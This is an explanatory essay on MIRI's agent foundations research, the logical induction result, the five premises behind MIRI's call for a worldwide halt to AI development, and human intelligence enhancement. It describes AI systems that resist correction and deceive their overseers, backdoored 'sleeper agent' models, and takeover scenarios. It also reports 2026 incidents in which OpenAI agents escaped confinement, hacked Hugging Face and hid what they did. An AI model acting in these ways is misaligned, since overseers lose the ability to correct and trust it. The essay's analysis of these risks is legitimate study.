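# Halting AI development to give alignment theory more time

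## What agent foundations is and what a halt would stop

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Agent foundations is a small, mathematical branch of alignment. Its researchers ask what agents, goals, beliefs and self-trust are, and look for answers that would hold for any sufficiently capable AI, whatever its design. The field is part of alignment theory, which covers all alignment work that relies mainly on argument and proof. Much of the research in agent foundations comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that made the field its main focus in 2013.

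Since 2023 MIRI has campaigned for an international agreement to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, because it believes alignment is moving too slowly to be ready before such AI arrives. This argument concerns alignment research as a whole, not just agent foundations, in which MIRI's leaders had little hope by 2024. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Nate Soares, who led it until 2023, thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its present level of intelligence. People who accept the case for a halt disagree about what extra time would do for agent foundations.

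### Why some researchers want a theory first

Engineers usually get a complicated machine right by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. This method may fail with a sufficiently strong general agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals across most domains in which humans can act. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that almost any goal is less likely to be achieved if someone replaces it with another, so an agent with the wrong goal has an incentive to resist correction and to deceive the people who might correct it. This hardly matters in today's systems, because programmers can shut them down and change their code. A superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or hide its aims until nobody could stop it.

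If that is right, developers must get the goals right in the first system able to overpower humanity. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes this as solving the problem "on the first critical try". The essay argues that alignment lacks the unlimited retries that science normally allows, not that it is impossible in principle.

On this view, tests on weaker systems would not settle the matter. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares such tests to judging how a candidate would use great power by giving them power in a board game while they know they are being watched. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 case in which an evolutionary search for an oscillator circuit produced a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have found that solution.

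Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked for a formal understanding of why a system should behave well outside the conditions it was tested in, and took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, but the description defines the ideal that practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for general intelligence before anyone built it.

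The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that it depends on a short interval between systems too weak to be dangerous and systems too strong to correct. One commenter on *The Problem*, on the web forum LessWrong, thought that three years of work on near-human systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. The second, which MIRI itself raises, is that a theory connecting behaviour in training to behaviour in deployment would also face its only full test when a superintelligence had a real chance to take over. People would have to trust the theory largely on its reasoning, which sets a very high standard for it.

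### What the field studies

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the subject through two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, seeing it through a screen and acting on it through a controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same material as everything else, so she can alter herself.

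Theorists understand Alexei well. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal version of him, called AIXI, which considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable and stands outside its environment, whereas a real AI is part of its environment, as Emmy is.

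Even a simple choice is hard for Emmy to reason about. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows her own program well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To compare the options, she must ask what would happen if she took the five. But she gives that event a probability of zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability has her divide zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant construct an agent that acts on proofs and does worse. Given enough time, it finds a valid proof that if it takes the ten, it will get nothing, so it takes the five. Taking the five makes the proven statement true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" clause is false.

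A different problem is how an agent can trust a successor, whether that is an improved version of itself or something smarter that it builds. The agent cannot check every move in advance, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. If the agent relies on formal proof, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents it from justifying that trust on the grounds that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, since a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

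Researchers also want goals that stay stable as the agent learns. A programmer might define the goal "make more diamond" in terms of atoms, and that goal has to keep its meaning when the agent discovers that atoms are not fundamental. The agent must also still allow people to correct it. In a toy version of this problem, the agent's preferences must lead it to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory solution in 2014.

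### Logical induction

One of the field's clearest results concerns reasoning with limited computation. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three other MIRI researchers, examines how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved.

Ordinary probability theory cannot answer this. It handles ignorance about the world, such as how a coin landed, but assumes that the reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from what they know. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every true statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not computed the digit would more sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10%.

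The paper opens with two conjectures that people believed without proof. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge has since proved with Anthropic's AI system Claude, as Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The other, the twin prime conjecture, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, and it was still open in September 2026. Han (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that Su Weijie, an OpenAI researcher, announced a proof that month that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 186. The previous record, 246, had stood for over a decade. How much more confident should the new result make anyone that the conjecture is true? Su thought a proof of it was still far off.

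Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 75% means the reasoner must buy or sell that share at 75 cents. A slow process of deduction releases proved theorems day by day. A trader is a rule for placing orders each day based on the prices so far, and it is efficient if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

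The criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the reasoner's prices, and a reasoner that meets it is called a logical inductor. Let T₁, …, Tₙ be the trades up to day n. Many sentences are still unsettled on that day, so the net worth of the trades depends on which of them are true. A world W is an assignment of "true" and "false" to these sentences that agrees, by truth-table logic, with the theorems released so far, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the net worth of the trades in that world. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days and all worlds still possible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

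Suppose a reasoner always prices a share in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the statement is proved on day 10. Before then, the trader could be down at most $4.50, in the worlds where the statement is false. The proof rules out those worlds, so every share is now worth a dollar. The trader is up $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000, and the profit grows without limit. The reasoner could have avoided this only by raising the price.

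Philosophers had long defended probability theory with a stricter test of this kind, which requires that no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from a rational person's bets. Only a reasoner who knew all of logic could pass, because a bookmaker who knew more mathematics could offer anyone else a bet that looked fair but was certain to lose. A reasoner with finite time can meet the standard if the test admits only efficient traders.

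The main theorem is that a computable algorithm meets the criterion. The proof starts with a single trader and shows that there are prices at which it makes almost nothing, provided that its orders change smoothly as prices change. Without that condition, a trader could buy shares in the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell them at any other, which would leave no workable price. A smooth trader must have some price at which it neither buys nor sells. The algorithm searches through lists of prices until it finds one that holds the trader's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, which keeps the total gain below one dollar forever. It then merges all the efficient traders into one giant trader, putting each on a budget and giving later ones less weight. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the giant trader could too, but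 the search holds the giant trader's winnings below a dollar, so none can.

A logical inductor's probabilities converge over time and become logically consistent in the limit. If an efficient procedure generates a stream of provable statements, the inductor learns to give them high probability long before it could verify them. It also learns to assign about 10% to "this digit is a 7" for digits that are hard to compute, and to trust its future beliefs over its present ones. The paper lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner. The researchers designed the algorithm to have two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others followed. The work grew out of a difficulty that had surprised them. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI's post announcing the result, Soares wrote that spotting provable patterns and spotting statistical ones had each been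 manageable alone, but that the team's simple methods for the two had seemed incompatible.

None of this gives engineers a program they can use in practice. The algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search, against a mixture that includes more and more of all possible efficient traders. Its guarantees hold in the limit, and there is no computable way to predict in general how long a logical inductor will take to become, say, 99% sure of a given theorem. Such a method would let a computer decide whether any given statement has a proof, which logicians know to be impossible. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on the one question that a decision depends on. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and hoped that engineers would one day relate working approximations to it, much as Shannon's tree helps to explain a chess program. It answers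 a question about belief that had been open for decades, but leaves open how to give an AI system any particular goal.

### Experimental alignment research

Other alignment researchers work on existing models and tend to define the problem more modestly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, whereas Soares and Fallenstein reserved the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The best-known method from machine learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they would rate highly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. Others deliberately build a fault into a model to study it. According to MIRI, a model in Anthropic's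 "Sleeper Agents" work of January 2024 received secret instructions in training and did not reveal them during evaluations.

Experimenters get an answer in days or weeks, and it can clearly prove them wrong, which helps any science. But they cannot easily show that a finding about today's models will carry over to a much stronger one. MIRI makes a similar complaint about human feedback, arguing that it shapes behaviour without fixing the goal behind it and fails once people can no longer judge the answers. Theorists, by contrast, prove theorems that cover agents of any strength, but it is often unclear whether a real system meets the assumptions.

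The name "agent foundations" dates from July 2016, when MIRI retitled its earlier agenda to distinguish it from a new one on machine learning, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI then planned to split its time about equally between the two, so they have not always been rivals. But theorists can work without any new models, while experimenters can study only existing ones.

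### Halt, pause and slowdown

Here, a halt means an enforced, open-ended, worldwide stop to work that makes general AI more capable. It would mainly stop the training of new frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In the January 2024 update, MIRI described the minimum as an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement with real enforcement. The moratorium would last until human understanding had changed drastically and developers could keep the resulting systems out of malicious or careless hands. A halt would also stop research into better methods for making general systems more capable. It would not stop proof-based theory, ordinary use of existing models, safety experiments on them, or narrow AI for tasks such as predicting protein structures. Proposals differ on these boundaries, and some kinds of safety research would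 be hard to classify.

A pause stops the same activities but has a planned or expected end, usually months or a few years away. Work then resumes whether or not anyone has solved the alignment problem. Yudkowsky drew the distinction in the title of his 2023 essay for *TIME*, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

In a slowdown, governments or companies lower the rate of progress, perhaps by capping the size of training runs or requiring lengthy tests before release, but no category of work stops and models keep improving. MIRI's fallback proposal, an "off switch", consists of the legal powers, hardware tracking and monitored sites that governments would need to impose a halt later, and is not itself a slowdown.

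For a theorist, a pause, a slowdown and a halt differ in practice by what ends the extra time. A pause ends on a set date. A slowdown moves the deadline back by an uncertain amount while AI systems keep getting more powerful. A halt ends when someone meets its exit condition, which is whatever the parties have agreed must be shown before development restarts, so it could in principle give slow theoretical research as long as it needs.

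Whether this would be worth having depends partly on whether the theory would get further in the added years. One commenter on MIRI's update thought alignment might be solved within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and pointed out that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach. MIRI's leaders were far less hopeful. It also depends on whether the result would be good enough to act on, even though the people relying on it could not test it on a superintelligence beforehand.

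## MIRI's argument that development must stop

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this was completely wrong when he first looked into alignment, and MIRI turned to that problem around 2003. For most of the next twenty years it put more hope in a technical solution than in governments.

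### From research to campaigning

In 2017 MIRI started a new research programme and kept most of it secret. Soares described the part that excited him most as a search for practical new foundations for AI that people could align. It avoided the usual method of machine learning, in which a computer gradually adjusts a network's numbers to improve its output and nobody designs the resulting machinery. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong, but he thought it was moving too slowly for the time left.

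MIRI did not extend this judgement to agent foundations, its public mathematical work, which continued separately. It still spoke well of that work, singling out Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the world, and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. But MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from anyone.

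Two essays by Yudkowsky made this pessimism public in 2022. He published *Death with Dignity* on 1 April, and although the title was partly an April Fool's joke, the despair was sincere. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a critical reply, summarises the essay as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work, so people should try to maximise the log odds of survival. On that scale, going from a 1% chance to 2% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%, so small gains are worth pursuing even when success is unlikely. *AGI Ruin*, published in June, gave detailed reasons for the pessimism. At the time, MIRI still thought a technical solution was more likely than an effective international agreement.

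The public reaction to ChatGPT changed that. In March 2023 *TIME* published Yudkowsky's essay calling for a halt, and for a week it was the magazine's most visited page. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that year, attended a US Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone present how likely they thought a disaster was. Bourgon wrote in the January 2024 strategy update that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of 2023.

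MIRI's new strategy put policy and communications ahead of research, and Bourgon gave two reasons for it. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It also had more hope of persuading governments. Despair about research cannot explain the change by itself, since MIRI's leaders had despaired for years without campaigning for a halt. Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to succeed.

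Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the update. She agreed that AI was dangerous and that MIRI could help with policy in the short term. But she thought MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run was research, and she wanted it to hire more people for experimental work. She argued that regulators needed a sound way to base safety standards on measurements, and that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for them. She also expected technical arguments addressed to government scientists and AI companies to achieve more than philosophical ones addressed to the public, and did not count on much regulatory success within one to three years. Almost three years later, governments have not agreed to a halt.

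Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to general readers in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's main claim as a prediction that, by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the book's full claim is narrower than its title, because it says everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agreed with this claim but would have added "probably".

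A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described what had happened since, including AI agents that automated hours of programming work, an Anthropic model that could hack as well as a nation state, and OpenAI agents that got loose on the internet and broke into other companies' systems. In October 2026, Soares said on a podcast that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He does not regard this as inevitable.

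### The five premises

MIRI has made its case in so many places that opponents complain of having no fixed target. The AI company Mechanize, in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, wrote that there was no standard argument to answer and settled on the 2025 book as the nearest thing to one. Taken together, MIRI's writings rely on five premises:

1. Aligning a superintelligence requires an understanding that nobody has.
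2. That understanding grows slowly.
3. Superintelligence will come sooner.
4. Nobody can undo a failed first attempt.
5. A worldwide halt is possible.

If the necessary knowledge will not exist in time, and the first failure cannot be undone, then the safe course is not to build superintelligence, provided that governments can stop everyone from building it. This argument depends heavily on the claim about timing. One reader of the 2024 update worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose too much credibility to argue for anything else. A MIRI staff member replied that they were comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

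### Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence

The evidence for this premise is mostly MIRI's judgement of the research so far. In 2024 MIRI thought humanity understood alignment far less well than the task was likely to require. It also thought most researchers were either working on questions peripheral to the main difficulties or assuming those difficulties away.

Yudkowsky also makes a more modest version of the argument in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He says his audience need not believe his exact predictions of disaster, only expect that things will not go well on the first serious try. This version is much easier to defend because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build the system. Similarly, an engineer should be able to explain why a bridge will stand before opening it to traffic, even if nobody can prove that it will fall.

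But the modest version does not support the book's title. Not knowing whether a method works is a reason for caution, but it does not show that almost every attempt would kill everyone. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares need to establish that current methods reliably produce the wrong goals and that wrong goals are lethal. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found the book less coherent than their earlier writing, with examples that do not quite make sense and premises they do not fully explain.

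Other experts' estimates vary widely. MIRI quotes the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has said that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and who in 2024 put the risk at more than 50%. Many people would stop a technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone, so there may be a case for a halt even if extinction is not nearly certain. The downsides of stopping would then have to be weighed against the risk, whereas they would be almost irrelevant if extinction were nearly certain.

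### Alignment research is slow

MIRI's own record is part of the evidence. The organisation, which spent about $7.4 million in 2020, worked on its 2017 programme for three years and produced too little for its leaders to keep it as their main project. *AGI Ruin* offers a historical comparison with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, an almost trivial function that researchers took decades to discover, test and adopt widely. It passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For decades most neural networks used a sigmoid function instead, which squeezes each unit's output into a narrow range. In networks with many layers, this makes the training signal fade away, a problem that ReLU largely avoids.

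Yudkowsky argues that the solution to alignment may look simple in hindsight, as replacing sigmoids with ReLUs in neural networks does now. He imagines a textbook from the future that lists the simple methods that work. Because developers don't have that textbook, he expects them to attempt superintelligence with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids. He does not claim the problem would be impossible for human scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

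A commenter on the 2024 update drew the opposite lesson from the history of science. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped that idea, and then much of it came at once. The commenter suspected that MIRI had some of its basic concepts wrong and was blaming the resulting difficulty on the problem itself. On this view, the field needs more people who start from different assumptions.

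The ether story shows that slow progress in the past does not prove that future progress will be slow. But it gives no reason to expect the breakthrough before a particular date, and the physicists had no deadline. MIRI's record is not strong evidence either, because it comes from a small group, much of which worked in secret on one approach, and Soares himself could not say why that approach failed.

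### Superintelligence will come first

In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The median answer was 9 years, or 2032, and most said less than ten. One answer of 52 years helped raise the mean to 14.6.

Some prominent forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner, after first pushing their dates back. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had worked on its timelines with FutureSearch, a forecasting company that has tracked how they changed. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, had pushed back his median date for AI that outperforms the leading companies' best engineers to late 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland had moved his to early 2032. In November 2026, the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported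 that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a level close to superintelligence, before 2028.

Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published it that same month in an assessment based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, connects these findings with the "intelligence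 explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1964. Good reasoned that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still.

There are good reasons not to rely on any single date. The same forecasters moved their estimates later during 2025 and then much earlier within ten months. METR measured well-specified tasks at one company, but research also involves choosing what to work on and noticing when a result is wrong. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

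MIRI's argument does not depend on a precise timeline forecast. If alignment would take several decades, there is too little time whether the forecast is 2027 or 2032. The premise that time is too short could be wrong if AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up other AI research, and some people want to delay a halt for this reason.

### Nobody can undo a failed first attempt

This premise depends on how quickly AI passes from correctable to uncontrollable. MIRI cites Go as evidence that the change could be quick. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human play and took three days to surpass every human player. MIRI also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can sometimes give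 an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Human brains evolved under much tighter limits, including the width of the birth canal.

Soares thinks that once an AI is far ahead, the details of how it would win hardly matter. Gioino reports that Soares compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. But the comparison assumes an even start. A strong amateur can beat a grandmaster who begins without enough of his pieces, and an AI begins on machines that people own and can switch off. The main disagreement is about how long that advantage would last against something much cleverer.

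Go may also be a poor guide. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing against itself millions of times. General AI has developed more unevenly, overtaking people at some tasks years before others. MIRI expects weaker systems to have this mix of skills. Critics who expect gradual progress think AI would first fail in smaller, survivable ways, and that developers would learn from those failures.

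Both sides can cite the events of summer 2026 as evidence. OpenAI's agents began escaping their confinement in May. In July about 700 of them hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many tried to hide what they had done. The critics predict serious failures like these in systems too weak to take over. Soares himself said the incident gave him hope, because it publicly demonstrated part of his argument without doing any known lasting harm. But warnings help only if people notice them and respond, and AI development continued after this one. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI did not disclose the problem until the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

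### Governments could stop it

MIRI's evidence that a halt is possible consists mostly of signs that people can be persuaded. Yudkowsky and colleagues add the reception of their book to the 2023 examples. The book won praise from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and a member of Congress held it up in the chamber in January 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

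A halt could also be enforced through the supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and a draft treaty from MIRI would have governments monitor them. When the podcast's host asked Soares what he would do with unlimited money, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling.

Enforcement is the hardest part of a halt. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over the *TIME* essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* because it discusses the possibility of military strikes on "rogue" data centres. One reader clarified that Yudkowsky wanted governments to adopt a clear policy on such strikes, not to carry out any particular strike now. Soares still holds this view. He compares such strikes to American strikes on Iranian uranium enrichment sites, and can imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian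 data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing superintelligence.

The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a hostile review of the book, argued that this plan would have a huge chance of starting a nuclear war and that the great powers probably would not trust one another to keep to it. The Iranian comparison does not show whether China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research, since Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Strikes might deter a small country that defied an agreement between the United States and China, but they could not safely force either of those two to join. Both governments would therefore have to want a halt before one could start, and MIRI's evidence of changing opinion comes almost entirely from the United States.

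MIRI's case for a halt requires only that a halt be more likely to work than the alternatives, even if it is unlikely. For people who cannot yet agree to a full halt, MIRI proposes first building an off switch for AI development, so that governments could act quickly after a frightening accident.

Even a feasible halt has drawbacks, which none of the five premises addresses. Good opened his 1964 paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Jefftk thinks Good feared that humanity would otherwise destroy itself. Someone who shares that fear, or who thinks that superintelligence would soon cure most diseases, will need a higher estimate of the danger from AI before agreeing to wait.

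### What MIRI wants the time for

In the 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about its technical alignment research having time to produce results unless policy gave the field more time. This comes close to the common summary that MIRI wants a halt so that agent foundations can finish, but Bourgon was referring to technical alignment research in general. MIRI had kept its agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 without trying to expand it, and the team left the organisation later in 2024.

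MIRI did not tie the end of the halt to any particular theory either. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI hoped that governments would agree to hold back frontier AI until somebody found "some realistic path forward", and it did not expect this to be quick. The drastic change in understanding that MIRI asks for in its strategy update is just as broad. Agent foundations might contribute to it, as might something nobody has thought of yet.

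MIRI does not want to do without superintelligence forever, and Bourgon said that doing so would be an enormous tragedy. He worried that regulators might find it hard to tell when it had become safe to continue development. He mentioned an alternative from Soares that would largely avoid this problem. Researchers would stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead work on raising human intelligence, where the risks are far lower and success is much easier to recognise.

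## Two uses of the time: theory now or smarter researchers first

Soares's alternative is human enhancement, meaning any biological or technical way to raise human intelligence, including copying a brain into a computer. He and Yudkowsky think it is the most promising use of the time a halt would provide, and they would leave alignment to enhanced successors. Other supporters of a halt would have today's theorists start work at once. The choice affects how long a halt would have to last and who would decide when to end it.

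### The hundred-years remark

Yudkowsky put his view most starkly in a late 2023 reply to readers of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a LessWrong discussion of a plan to copy human brains into computers soon enough to help with alignment. Such a copy, called an emulation or upload, might think much faster than the original person. Yudkowsky did not believe that faster researchers would be enough, though he expected that people could also make the copies smarter. One reader, Kaarel, thought that ordinary researchers could probably solve alignment in a hundred years if it was solvable at all.

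In his reply, Yudkowsky guessed that after a century of work these researchers would settle on a "plausible-sounding non-solution", and that everyone would die as a result. The reply also appears in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's running list of what he posts there. The discussion was online by 3 November 2023, and participants in a later dialogue, *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, quoted his comment as recent.

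A year earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had not ruled out that human scientists could succeed with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The two statements are consistent, because retries would expose a bad theory. Without retries, researchers have to rely on their own judgement, which he does not trust. He also wrote, in *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands* (Yudkowsky, 2023), that 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough without enhancement, because the academic bureaucracy cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work.

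One reader of the hundred-years comment asked whether it applied to the best tenth of researchers, or to many copies of Yudkowsky himself. Another, Simon Fischer, asked whether Yudkowsky was assuming that somebody would definitely build the AI at the end, using whichever solution looked best. The guess depends heavily on that assumption. It comes true only if the researchers accept a wrong answer and somebody then acts on it, so nobody would die if the researchers admitted after a century that they still did not know.

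### Why greater intelligence is supposed to help

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their reasoning in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Part of their reasoning is that smarter people have better ideas. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before anyone could observe that clocks on satellites run at a different rate from clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment needs people who can work out the right theory from so little evidence, because the decisive evidence about a superintelligence may arrive too late to use.

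The other part is knowing when an idea is bad. Alchemists were sure they were close to making gold, and could not tell that feeling from real knowledge. Scientists still cling to pet theories until experiments force them to stop. This rarely matters much, because an alchemist's mistake does not kill everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice themselves rationalising and correct for it. Such people would still make mistakes, but would be right when they expected something to work.

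Yudkowsky cares much more about this ability than about any particular method. Vanessa Kosoy, the theorist behind infra-Bayesianism, asked him how enhanced people would solve the problem, if not by clever theory and safe experiments. He answered that they could do it however they liked, and that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder".

It is also the least supported part of the argument. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years looking for a unified field theory without finding one that worked. Both had some of the best ideas in the history of science, but neither could reliably recognize his own bad ones. An enhancement programme would therefore have to improve self-criticism as well as brilliance, and nobody has shown that the two increase together.

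If overconfidence is the main problem, there may be easier remedies. One LessWrong commenter suggested that research organisations make it their central aim to be extremely certain before acting. They could, for instance, pay people to attack every proposed solution. That would probably help, but someone would still have to judge which attacks had succeeded, and Yudkowsky thinks present institutions cannot do that.

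### Benson-Tilsen's wider case

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, now works on human intelligence amplification (HIA). In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), written as tsvibt, he argues that HIA would reduce the danger from AI for reasons that go well beyond alignment research. In one argument, a "reversal test", he considers whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and thinks it would not. Since it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the safest, he concludes that raising it probably helps. He does not claim that this is a proof, and his answer about lowering intelligence is open to doubt, because a less intelligent humanity would take longer to build superintelligence, and MIRI's main complaint is that superintelligence is coming too soon.

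His better argument is that extra intelligence should help people trying to build a safe AI more than people who just want a powerful one. People who just want a powerful AI can learn by trial and error, because a failed attempt leaves them with a weak system. People who want a safe one may get only one try, so they have to do more of the work by thinking. He also expects millions of very able people to cure diseases and make society richer, which would remove much of the reason to build superintelligence.

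One objection is that some of these people would work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is a real drawback, but replies that smarter researchers would see more easily what they were building, and that the rest would find it harder to ignore warnings from people who were plainly more capable. But if Jacob Coxon is right about what people building AI believe, most of them have carried on despite knowing the danger. A halt would weaken the objection by making the dangerous work illegal, though inspectors would then have to enforce the ban against people smarter than themselves.

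### How long each route would take

Embryo selection is the most readily available method, but the slowest to take effect. A laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation and, for each one, adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with intelligence. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest total. They can choose only among the combinations their own genes produced, so one round gives a limited gain. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update thought that repeating the process over a few generations could produce much smarter people within "a century or two".

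Gene editing would change the variants directly. In a 2025 LessWrong post, a developer of the technique thought it could produce healthy children of exceptional intelligence within about five to eight years. The main obstacle was reliably turning an edited cell into an embryo, and a promising project needed $4 million for tests in primates. Yudkowsky called such work one of the most important projects in the world and said somebody should fund it. A reader pointed out that MIRI held about $19.8 million in assets at the end of 2023 and could pay for the primate tests itself.

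If the method arrived between 2030 and 2033, and a person needs about 25 years to reach the edge of a research field, the first of these children would start work in the second half of the 2050s. The developer's date may well be optimistic. He pointed out that breeders have made chickens forty standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, though he acknowledged that they sacrificed the birds' health to do it. Intelligence also may not respond the way weight does.

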